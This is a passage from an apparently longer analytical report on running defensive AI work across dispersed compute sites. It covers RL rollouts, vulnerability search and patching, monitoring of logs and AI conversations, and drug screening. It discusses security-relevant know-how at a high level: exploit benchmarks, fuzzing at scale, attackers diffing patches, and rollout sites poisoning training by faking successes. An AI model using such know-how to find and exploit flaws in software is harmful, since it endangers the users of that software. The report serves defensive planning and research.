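Developers can usually make the 320-second transfer much shorter, because an RL update changes each parameter only slightly. The trainer keeps a precise copy of the parameters, but the rollout machines use numbers rounded to 16 or 8 bits. According to notes from the conference AI Engineer (2026), adjacent numbers near 1 are about 0.0078 apart in a common 16-bit format. If each step moves a parameter by 0.00001, hundreds of steps may pass before the rounded number changes.

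Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) reports that about 99% of 16-bit parameters are identical from one RL step to the next. The trainer can therefore send only the parameters that changed, and the rollout machines can reconstruct the new model exactly. The compression used in low-communication pretraining, by contrast, discards information.

Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* and Baseten give sizes for two large models. Both companies sell computing services for this kind of work, so they have an interest in showing it is practical.

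| Example | Full model | One update | Full model at 25 Gbps | Update at 25 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI, sample model | 1,100 gigabytes | 21.8 gigabytes | 352 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Baseten, GLM-5.3 | 769 gigabytes | 1.7 gigabytes | 246 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

A site that joins late still has to download the full model once, but even that takes only minutes.

Developers can shrink the updates further by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes adapters of a few megabytes, which the trainer shares with rollout machines through ordinary cloud storage. However, a very small adapter may limit how much the model can learn.

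### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, tested asynchronous RL with volunteers' machines in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of training that started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A trusted cluster ran the trainer, and anyone could contribute machines for rollouts. According to Epoch AI, there were more than 800 of these rollout machines.

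Relay servers sent each new version of the model, 62 gigabytes in size, to the contributors in 14 minutes on average, a speed of about 590 Mbps. Collecting enough checked rollouts for the next batch took another 22 minutes in an experiment with shorter answers and 29 minutes in the main run, which had longer ones. A full batch was therefore ready 36 to 43 minutes after the transfer began. The trainer needed 21 or 22 minutes for its own part of the cycle. The wait for a full batch was thus about two trainer cycles, which fits the two-step delay that Jaghouar and colleagues allowed, and the trainer was rarely idle.

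The team sent the whole model every time. If they had sent only the 1% or 2% of parameters that changed, each transfer could have taken well under a minute, and a one-step delay might have been enough for the shorter answers.

Trusted machines checked that the contributors' rollouts came from the right model. Checking a rollout was up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can check a finished text all at once.

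The rollout machines used about 4.5 times as much computing power as the trainer, partly because the team discarded any group whose attempts all had the same score and generated new groups until the batch was full.

The finished model was slightly better than its starting point at the mathematics and programming it had practiced, and slightly worse at following instructions:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
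|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

These gains are small, but they are weak evidence of how much dispersing the rollouts hurt learning. QwQ-32B had already had extensive RL, which left less to improve, and nobody trained the same model on the same tasks in one cluster for comparison. Better evidence comes from a preliminary test, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned as well with delays of up to four steps as with none.

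Prime Intellect specializes in dispersed training, but it trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster, according to Epoch AI.

### How much staleness a model can tolerate

Stale rollouts can mislead the trainer because they show what an older model tends to do. The standard correction is importance sampling. As Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, explain, the trainer multiplies each token's contribution by

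$$w = \frac{\pi}{\mu}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trainer's current model gives the token and $\mu$ is the probability that the older model gave it. If the older model chose a token with probability 0.2 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times as much.

Small differences compound over a long rollout. If every token's ratio is 1.01, the ratio for a 1,000-token rollout is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and that one rollout could dominate the update. Trainers therefore often cap the ratios or discard rollouts that are too old.

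INTELLECT-2 used a simpler approach. Its trainer treated stale rollouts as if the latest model had written them, and relied on the delay being short. It made eight small updates from each batch. The usual form of GRPO doesn't cap the ratios that arise during these updates for unsuccessful attempts, so a single token could cause a huge change. Jaghouar and colleagues capped them at 4, which made training much more stable.

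The acceptable lag has varied between experiments. In preliminary tests on software engineering, NVIDIA found that a lag of four steps was too much. But *Stable Asynchrony*, a paper on a correction method called VCPO, reports stable training on mathematics and reasoning with a lag of 128 steps. Shen and colleagues report that another method, REINFORCE Zero, learned on tool-use tasks at a lag of 64 steps. It remained stable for 20,000 updates and completed training steps 2.4 times as fast as synchronous training.

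Part of the disagreement may come from a problem that looks like staleness. Developers usually run rollouts and training with different programs, which can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Shen and colleagues found that importance sampling handles older parameters well but does not remove this mismatch. Once they made the two programs agree, they no longer needed to reject samples. In earlier work on one model, exact agreement had slowed rollouts by 8.7%. A defender using several kinds of chip would probably find agreement harder to achieve.

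The results at high lag are encouraging, but developers don't yet have a dependable method. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a survey of current methods, finds that nearly all the leading developers of open-weight models use asynchronous RL with different corrections, none of which is robust at high lag.

This matters a great deal when time is short. If the maximum lag is $k$ steps and each rollout takes $t$ hours, the trainer can make at most $k$ updates during one rollout. A run of $N$ updates therefore takes at least

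$$T = \frac{N \times t}{k}$$

If each rollout takes an hour and the limit is four steps, 1,000 updates take at least 250 hours. With a limit of 64, they could take 16 hours. More rollout machines would not help, because they cannot make a single rollout finish sooner.

### Training across continents

Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor, is the clearest large example of dispersed rollouts. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters, continued its pretraining, mainly on code, and then used RL. The production run used GPUs in three regions, with rollouts in both the United States and Europe.

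After every step, the trainer uploaded the changed parameters to cloud storage. The update for the whole model was only a few gigabytes. Each rollout site downloaded it and rebuilt the new version without a direct connection to the trainer. Fireworks AI, which ran the rollouts, posted that the sites received new versions every 5 to 10 minutes, according to the aggregator PulseAugur. Sending all the parameters over a 25 Gbps link would have taken more than half of that time.

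Cursor also reduced staleness by letting rollout machines switch to a newer model in the middle of an attempt. This loosens the limit on training time, because the later tokens of a long attempt come from a more recent version.

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts, which creates extra return traffic. Tiny numerical differences can make the trainer route a token to different experts than the rollout machines did, so Cursor had the rollout machines send back a record of which experts they used in every layer. In a model with 60 such layers and eight experts per token, this takes 480 numbers per token. For 41 million tokens, at 2 bytes per number, this would come to 39 gigabytes, which is more than the updates going the other way, but a 25 Gbps link could carry it in 13 seconds.

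The model attempted its programming tasks in virtual machines running on ordinary processors in four regions. The rollout and virtual-machine services failed partly or completely many times, but the training job survived.

Composer 2 scored much higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, on most of the tests. It scored 61.3 versus 36.0 on Cursor's own benchmark and 61.7 versus 47.3 on Terminal-Bench. The extra pretraining accounts for some of this gain, so the scores don't measure the effect of RL alone.

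The software company Cognition also trained its model SWE-1.7 this way, starting from another Kimi model, K2.7. CoreWeave's description of a conference talk, *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), refers to "globally distributed RL" with compressed updates sent between data centers. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, report that RL raised the model's score from 30.1% to 42.3% on the programming benchmark FrontierCode and from 72.7% to 81.5% on Terminal-Bench.

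Neither company has published a comparison with the same run at a single site. But both produced competitive models, so dispersed rollouts evidently work at the trillion-parameter scale.

### How much of training is rollouts

The benefit of dispersing rollouts depends on how much of the work they make up. Their share of chip time is larger than their share of operations, which would be about a quarter because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. Chips that generate text perform far fewer operations per second because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed in RL and 15% to 35% in pretraining.

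Let $g$ be the number of tokens generated for each token used in training, and let $u_r$ and $u_t$ be the fractions of peak speed that the rollout machines and the trainer reach. The rollouts' share of accelerator time is then

$$s = \frac{g/u_r}{g/u_r + 3/u_t}$$

Rollouts take up 50% of the total computing capacity if the rollout machines reach 10% of peak speed, the trainer reaches 30% and every rollout is used. If the developer discards three out of four rollouts, their share rises to 80%, about the same as in INTELLECT-2. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the share to keep growing as developers train models on harder tasks, because fewer attempts will succeed.

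RL's share of the computation used to make a frontier model is much less certain. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports Cursor's disclosure that Composer 1.5's RL used more computation than its base model's pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training. These reports suggest that RL has become a large part of training, but they don't give a typical share. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says there is little public data on how RL scales.

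No leading developer appears to have published what share of its computation goes to rollouts and synthetic data, the text that models write for use in later training. If RL makes up half of the computation and rollouts take 80% of RL, 40% of the whole job can be spread among sites. If RL makes up only a tenth, the figure is 8%. Synthetic data would add to either figure, because machines can generate it independently too.

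### Adapting an existing model for defense

A defender who starts with a finished model can skip pretraining, so rollouts make up a much larger share of the work. Many security tasks also suit RL because a program can score them, for instance by checking whether an input crashes a piece of software, or whether a repair stops the crash without breaking anything else.

Recent results suggest this could be worthwhile. In September 2026, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) described a model made by applying RL to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. SWE-2.1 followed eleven weeks later, also trained from Kimi K3 with RL alone. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), it scored 27.3% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting security flaws, up from 12.1% for SWE-2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.5%. Cognition attributes the improvement largely to broader training on general intelligence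 and long tasks, so training aimed at security might achieve more. Attackers can use the same skill, and they can also apply RL to openly available models.

Specialized training may not carry over to unfamiliar software, though. Cognition trained another model, SWE-check, to find bugs quickly and cheaply, but it did worse than the leading models on problems unlike those in its training. A defender could face many such problems in an emergency.

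The trainer still has to be a tightly coupled cluster, because it calculates gradients for the whole model. Its speed also limits how many other sites are useful. If rollouts take four times as much computing power as training, a trainer with 50,000 H100-equivalents can use the rollouts from about 200,000 elsewhere. To use more, the defender would need a larger trainer or a good reason to discard more rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that DiLoCo might allow several trainers to work together, but leave this for future work.

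Rollout sites can be much smaller than training sites, but they still need enough memory to hold the model. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte, which is more than the memory of a dozen H100s. A few connected servers can hold it, but a home computer cannot.

The starting model also has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. In one of Prime Intellect's preliminary tests, a 7-billion-parameter model hardly improved until the researchers removed the tasks it solved more than half the time or less than an eighth of the time. If a model cannot find a certain kind of flaw, more failed attempts will not teach it to. The defender would then need easier practice tasks or a stronger model, which may require another pretraining run.

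Spreading the rollouts also creates security risks. Each rollout site usually holds a complete copy of the model, so an intruder has more places to steal it from. An intruder could also report failed attempts as successes, which would train the model to do the wrong thing. INTELLECT-2's rollout machines ran the generated code themselves, which is risky if an attacker may control some of them. A defender could instead have each site send back its proposed exploits and repairs, then test them on trusted machines.

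## Defensive tasks that can be split among sites

A defender who already has a good enough model can use scattered accelerators without training anything. Each site loads its own copy of the model, and the copies work on different files, conversations or molecules. The sites don't have to exchange data until someone collects the results, so slow links between them do little harm.

### How many accelerators one copy needs

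A large model needs several accelerators per copy. At 8 bits per parameter, it takes up a gigabyte of memory for every billion parameters, plus some extra for the text it is working on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and servers usually hold eight. The table gives the smallest practical group for four models:

| Model | Memory for the parameters | H100s per copy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 32 gigabytes | 1 |
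| Llama 3 405B | 405 gigabytes | 8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 671 gigabytes | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 gigabytes | 40 |

Operators often choose larger groups of GPUs for efficiency. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes groups of 32 GPUs that process prompts and groups of 320 that generate the replies.

The accelerators in a group should be in one building. If tensor parallelism had to cross 1,000 km of fiber, a model with GPT-3's 96 layers would take about a second per token, so a 1,000-token reply would take 16 minutes. Splitting the layers evenly between two sites would add only about 10 milliseconds per token, but there is little reason to do this because almost any data center has room for 40 GPUs.

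The traffic between sites is light. A hundred thousand tokens of program code are about 400 kilobytes of text, so a 5 Gbps link could deliver about 1,500 such assignments per second. The model is much larger, but each site has to receive it only once, and a terabyte takes 27 minutes at that speed. A million H100s could therefore run 62,500 copies of DeepSeek v3 whether they were at one site or spread across a thousand, which makes small sites useful for this work even though they would slow down a training run.

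Four defensive tasks divide in this way:

| Task | Unit of work | Sent out | Returned | Where results come together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching code for vulnerabilities | A group of files, a recent change or one entry point to a program | Code and a description of the program | A report and an input that triggers the flaw | Removing duplicates and ranking the rest |
| Writing and testing patches | One confirmed flaw | Code, the triggering input and tests | Changed lines and test results | Merging the patches and testing the whole program |
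| Screening logs or AI outputs | An hour of one server's log, or one conversation | Text | A score and perhaps an alert | Linking alerts from different places |
| Screening candidate drugs | One molecule and one protein | The protein's structure and a list of molecules | Scores for the best molecules | Ranking them and choosing some to test |

### Searching code for vulnerabilities

Most current searches use agents, models that work through many steps with tools such as a code browser or a command line. A single agent does badly when it has to search a whole program. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the developers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent that had to audit an entire project found under 1% of them.

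The researchers then split the projects into 740 groups of files and gave each group to a separate agent, along with a description of the project and access to the rest of its code. This raised the share of bugs found roughly tenfold, and the best model found 20.8%. No agent needed another's results, so all 740 could have run at once in different countries.

DARPA, a US defense research agency, tested more complete systems in its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on versions of real open-source programs. The organizers had planted 63 flaws. The systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, by ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest. The systems also found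 real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by ARPA-H's count and 25 by the later count in *SoK*.

All the teams used fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until something goes wrong. Each fuzzer used one harness, a small program that feeds inputs to a particular part of the software. Most teams had their fuzzers share promising inputs. Language models read the code, suggested likely flaws and wrote inputs that might trigger them. The fuzzers then varied those inputs.

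This sharing can tolerate a delay, because a fuzzer has plenty of other inputs to try before the newest one arrives. Some of the programs were large. Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic, had 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, but sending all 21 or so gigabytes takes only 34 seconds at 5 Gbps.

Removing duplicates caused more trouble. One team's system produced over 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Other systems made the opposite mistake and treated five separate flaws in one function as the same flaw.

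The seven teams had enough computing power. Each had a budget of $135,000 for cloud computing and model use, or $945,000 in total. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by the finalist Trail of Bits, puts total spending at $359,000 for 1.9 million model queries and 54 million lines of code. Reliability mattered more than computing power. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that just applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

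Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source programs, each on its own machines. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had used more than 25,000 machines for fuzzing and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. By May 2025, Google credited OSS-Fuzz with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects.

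Google's Big Sleep agent instead reads code. In an early search of the database program SQLite, Google's researchers gave the agent recent code changes, each as a separate assignment, and asked it to look for related mistakes that nobody had fixed. In 2024 it found a vulnerability this way, which the researchers failed to rediscover with 150 processor-hours of fuzzing. In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found its first 20 vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software.

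OpenAI's Codex Security also scans code changes. SecurityWeek reports that it first describes what a program does and where an attacker might reach it, then searches for flaws, rates them and proposes patches. According to The Hacker News (2026), it scanned more than 1.2 million changes in 30 days of testing and produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. It therefore averaged about 28 changes per minute and one critical finding per 1,500 changes.

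*Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the largest search with published results, in which Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects over a few months. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. About 50 partner organizations searched their own software and together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. In the tools Anthropic shares from this work, one agent maps a program, assigns parts of it to other agents, and sorts through their findings.

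### Writing and testing patches

A defender can usually patch different flaws as separate jobs, and can also give the same flaw to several agents. The winning team in DARPA's final had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its tests. A site can also do most of the testing locally. It compiles the patched program, checks that the triggering input no longer triggers the flaw, and runs the program's ordinary tests.

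Some steps require looking at all the patches together, because two patches may change the same lines or one patch may fix several reported flaws. Four of the seven teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would fix every flaw they had found.

A patch that passes the tests can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, both using a model from early 2025. For the flaws where an agent's patch passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 38% of one agent's results and 46% of the other's were still wrong. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did, including one that made an image library produce the wrong colors. Running the models cost $341, but checking their patches took two person-weeks.

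Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a defender who generates thousands of patches at once still needs better tests as well as more accelerators. Several of the more accurate systems tested each patch against many triggering inputs, and some fuzzed the repaired program again. Both checks are easy to split among sites.

### Screening logs and AI outputs

A defender can also have copies of a model check computer logs for signs of a break-in, or an AI service's conversations for signs of misuse. Each copy scores its own piece of text.

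Logs can be too bulky to move. A company that records 100 terabytes a day would need more than 9 Gbps around the clock to send them to another site. It makes more sense to run the model where the logs are and send only the alerts. Conversations contain less data, but if a monitor has to check each reply before the user sees it, placing the monitor on another continent adds roughly a tenth of a second to the wait.

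One site has to collect and link the alerts, because a careful attacker leaves only a small trace in each place. One odd login means little, but the same odd login at 200 companies within an hour is probably an attack. Someone misusing an AI service can likewise spread a harmful project over many accounts, so each conversation looks innocent. At a kilobyte per alert, a million alerts total only a gigabyte, so receiving alerts from all the sources matters more for the linking site than having a fast connection.

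More screening also means more false alarms. If a service checks a billion conversations a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it has a million false alarms a day. A stronger model could recheck them, again in parallel. If it cleared 99%, people would still have to review 10,000 a day.

### Screening candidate drugs

If someone used AI to help design a pathogen, defenders would want a drug against it quickly. An early step in finding one is docking, in which a program estimates how well a molecule would fit a protein that the pathogen needs. Each estimate is independent of the others, and many docking programs run on ordinary processors.

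Suppose each estimate takes one processor core 15 seconds. A billion molecules would take a single core 475 years, but 10,000 cores would finish in 17 days and a million cores in about four hours. The sites would need little data, since the protein's structure usually takes up less than a megabyte and a billion molecules written as short text codes take up about 50 gigabytes. Each site returns its best candidates, and one computer sorts the combined list.

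The laboratory work that follows is much harder to speed up. In a 2019 study, Lyu, Wang and colleagues docked 138 million molecules to the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain, but had only 549 of them made and tested. Promising molecules then need animal studies and human trials, which can take years. Screening a hundred times as many molecules may supply better candidates, but it won't shorten the trials.

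### Why more machines find fewer new flaws

A search for vulnerabilities can divide perfectly among sites and still give poor returns. Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model of fuzzing. If a random input triggers bug $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of bugs found with $n$ inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose a program has ten bugs that each appear on one input in a million, ten that each appear on one in 10 million, ten that each appear on one in 100 million, and so on. Testing 10 million inputs finds about 17 bugs, 100 million finds 27, and a billion finds 37. Each tenfold increase in machines finds only ten more bugs, because the remaining ones are much rarer.

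Böhme and Falk found the same pattern when they fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs. Each equal increase in the number of bugs found required multiplying the number of machines. They treated a longer run as a run on more machines instead of actually using thousands of them. They also assumed that sharing inputs took no time, so in practice more machines would be needed.

Finding the same bugs sooner takes far fewer extra machines than finding new ones. By one calculation, replacing one machine with 512 cuts the time needed to find a given number of bugs in a set of test programs from five hours 40 minutes to under a minute. A defender who wants a year's worth of ordinary search results by tomorrow can therefore make good use of every available site.

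The amount of computation needed to find new bugs can also protect the defender. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google uses 100 times as many for a month and finds five more critical ones. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another 100 times as many machines, 250 million, to find at most five more in a month. This protects users only if the fixes reach them before the attacker strikes and the attacker has no better way to search.

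Using language models to write test inputs can avoid the worst of the diminishing returns from fuzzing. In DARPA's final, the competitors found 22 planted flaws that ordinary parallel fuzzing missed in six-hour tests. Triggering many of them required an input in a complicated format, such as a particular kind of PDF file, which random changes almost never produce. A language model can read the code that checks the format and write a suitable input.

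Repeated searches with language models have diminishing returns too. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library. Three scans found 75.8% of everything the ten found together, and five found 85.7%. Repetition also couldn't make up for gaps in the method. Sixteen vulnerabilities never reached the model, eight of them because the scanner had no rule for that type of flaw.

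Having a model reason longer helps in a similar way. When Paina and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna from its lowest to its highest setting, the cost rose about 16-fold, from $8 to $131, and the share of the developers' bugs it found rose about threefold, from 5.3% to 17.3%. The highest setting was still good value, since Luna found slightly more bugs than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol did at its medium setting, which cost $678.

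How soon the returns fall depends on the model. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave seven models up to 3 million tokens of output for each of 12 Windows components. During the last million tokens, Luna found nothing new, GLM found five more bugs and Opus found 14. Sol found 43, more than Grok found with its entire budget. A defender using a strong model may still have many bugs to find after a long search.

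Using several copies helps most when they make different mistakes. If any two copies' errors have correlation $\rho$, a standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent opinions that $N$ copies are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones, 100 copies are worth 4.8, and no number of copies is worth more than five. Using different models, tools and instructions may therefore be more useful than adding another thousand identical copies. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small trial whether a group of agents has this kind of limit.

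### When agents work as a team

Agents can also work together on a single job, such as rewriting a vulnerable program. Their messages are small, so distance hardly matters. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), agents on programming teams could write to one another. Among the teams given little guidance, the most talkative wrote about 13,700 characters per task, or 14 kilobytes. The main burdens of coordination are the extra text that agents have to write and read, and the mistakes they make when they misunderstand one another.

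Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. They tried four kinds of team, with and without a coordinator, and models from three companies. The table gives average scores for the best kind of team on each task:

| Task | One agent | Best team | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | +81% |
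| Web research | 0.318 | 0.347 | +9% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.664 | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.350 | +2% |
| Repairing software | 0.522 | 0.511 | −2% |
| Crafting objects in a game | 0.568 | 0.346 | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to split, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Crafting an object requires a short series of steps in the right order, and teams of agents wasted much of their budget discussing those steps. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Teams tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

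Comparing teams of agents with single agents at equal computation may be the wrong test for a defender with idle accelerators, who can use a team that needs more computation if it gets better results. But extra computation doesn't always help. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team with two to three times the computation only tied with one agent. In *PACE* (2026), teams did better on questions that take several steps of reasoning when each system could write only 100 tokens of reasoning, but single agents did slightly better with 1,000 or more.

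Samway and colleagues found that teams of agents had a clearer advantage over single agents on a harder task, recreating a program without seeing its code. But the teams cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. The extra time is a serious drawback in an emergency.

The gains came mainly from planning, when agents explored how the original program behaved. Two cheap planning agents raised the score 3.2% above that of one agent working alone, and 16 raised it 7.1%. Adding more than four agents to write or check the code brought no further improvement. The planners could each explore a different part of the program, like agents searching for bugs, but the lead agent had to fit all the writers' code together. Larger programs may leave room for larger teams. *Agensh* (2026) tests teams of up to 1,024 agents on such jobs, including programs with millions of lines of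 code.

Teams of agents work best when someone has divided the job beforehand. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) finds that agents with assigned tasks speed up roughly as parallel computers do, whereas teams that organize themselves make conflicting changes, send too many messages and wait for slow members. Messages are a particular problem in large teams because, if every agent reads one message from every other, ten agents read 90 messages and 100 agents read 9,900. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that the amount of text grows with the square of the number of agents, and that performance rises and then falls as teams grow.

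### Confirming findings and deploying patches

By the time of its May 2026 report, Anthropic was finding flaws much faster than people could check and patch them. Security firms and its own staff had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% of those checked were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the developers responsible, who had patched 75. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, developers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws of any severity that Anthropic had reported to 281 projects.

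The security expert Bruce Schneier found these numbers odd and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticized the company for withholding details that would let others check its account. Anthropic's explanation is that many reports were recent, some patches came without a public notice, and volunteer developers were overloaded. Some developers had asked the company to slow down. The figures are now old, and later progress is hard to follow. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that Anthropic did not update its public list of disclosed flaws until the project was nearly five months old.

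More accelerators could speed up checking bug reports. Paina and colleagues had pairs of AI models judge each report and try to demonstrate the bug. If the first pair disagreed, a second pair decided. Human graders agreed with the models on 93% of the bugs for which both reached a verdict. These checks can be spread among sites as easily as the search itself.

Fixing the flaws is harder to speed up. Serious flaws found in Anthropic's search took an average of two weeks to patch. If finding a flaw took a day, making the search instant would shorten the total from 15 days to 14, as Amdahl's law would predict. The 281 projects had received almost six reports each, so a project that fixed them one at a time at that pace would need about 11 weeks. The average patch in DARPA's final took 45 minutes, but no developer had to decide whether to trust it.

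Developers may never fix many lesser bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs reported by AI agents would stay unfixed for at least ten years. These are ordinary bugs, and many may be harmless. But each report takes time to read, so a defender should rank the findings before sending them.

Organizations that control their own code can fix vulnerabilities much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's model. Companies using another Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 in their own software in three weeks. A government in a crisis could therefore get quick results by giving models and computing power to the companies that maintain important software, and by paying people to help volunteer projects.

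A patch protects users only after they install it. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital or power plant usually has to test an update first, because a faulty one could shut down its equipment. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find out what the patch fixed.

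## Defensive tasks that need one tightly coupled cluster

Ordinary pretraining, detailed physical simulation and long chains of reasoning are defensive tasks that run slower or gain nothing when split among distant sites, because their steps depend on earlier ones. The amount of hardware they need in one place varies widely. A large training run may need hundreds of thousands of accelerators, whereas a chain of reasoning needs only enough to hold one copy of a model.

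### Pretraining against a deadline

A defender might want a stronger model because the existing ones miss flaws that an attacker's model can find, and further post-training has stopped helping. The number of accelerators the run needs depends on how soon the model has to be ready:

$$N = \frac{C}{r\,u\,T}$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations in the run, $T$ is the time available, $r$ is an accelerator's peak speed and $u$ is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second. At 30% of that speed, a run as large as Grok 4's, about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, needs the following:

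| Time for the calculation | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 96,000 |
| 30 days | 320,000 |
| 10 days | 960,000 |

Colossus 2 could just about meet the ten-day deadline if all its current users stopped using it. The defender would also need time to prepare the data, test the settings on small models and post-train the large model.

Adding accelerators eventually stops speeding up training, even inside one building, because the training steps have to run in order. By the square-root trend for critical batch size, a run on 20 trillion tokens can use batches of about 110 million tokens and takes about 180,000 steps. The run would take ten days at 5 seconds per step, or four days at 2 seconds. Even an unlimited batch size would only halve the number of steps.

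A defender in a hurry therefore wants shorter steps, which make distance more of a problem. Over a 100 Tbps link, exchanging the gradient of a trillion-parameter model takes 3% of training time with 5-second steps and 14% with 1-second steps.

Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic, but nobody has published a frontier-size run that used it. If the model turned out badly, a defender with 30 days probably wouldn't have time to start again, as a company with a year to spare would. The safer plan is to pretrain at the largest site by the ordinary method and give the other sites work that divides easily, such as generating training data and, later, rollouts.

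### One long simulation or many short ones

Suppose a defender has found a molecule that might block a protein in a dangerous virus and wants to simulate how the two interact. A molecular dynamics program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step typically covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one microsecond takes about 500 million steps.

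If a cluster needs half a millisecond per step, the simulation takes about three days. If the defender splits the atoms between two sites 1,000 km apart, each site has to wait at least 5 milliseconds per step for data about the atoms at the other site, so the waiting alone takes 29 days.

More bandwidth would not fix this. If a cube of a million atoms is split in half, perhaps 50,000 lie close enough to the dividing plane to affect the other half, and their positions take up less than a megabyte. A 100 Gbps link can send that in about 0.05 milliseconds. Electric forces reach farther, so real programs exchange somewhat more data. In data-parallel training, by contrast, the messages are so large that the signal delay hardly matters.

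The sites could exchange data less often if each one also simulated a margin of the other's region, wide enough that nothing beyond it could affect the site's own atoms before the next exchange. But the cube is only about 100 atoms across, and a margin wide enough for 100 steps would cover the whole cube. This method suits much larger simulations in which effects travel slowly, such as those of air flowing over a city.

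A huge cluster would not help with the million-atom simulation either. With 1,000 GPUs, each would have only 1,000 atoms and would spend most of its time communicating. Such a simulation may run best on one server or a few.

Many short simulations, by contrast, can run anywhere. Folding@home worked this way. A thousand computers could each simulate one nanosecond in about four minutes, for a total of one microsecond. Whether this can replace the long simulation depends on what the defender is looking for. If the molecule may suddenly change shape at any moment, and does so after an average wait of $\tau$, the chance of seeing it happen in $N$ runs of length $t$ is

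$$P = 1 - e^{-Nt/\tau}$$

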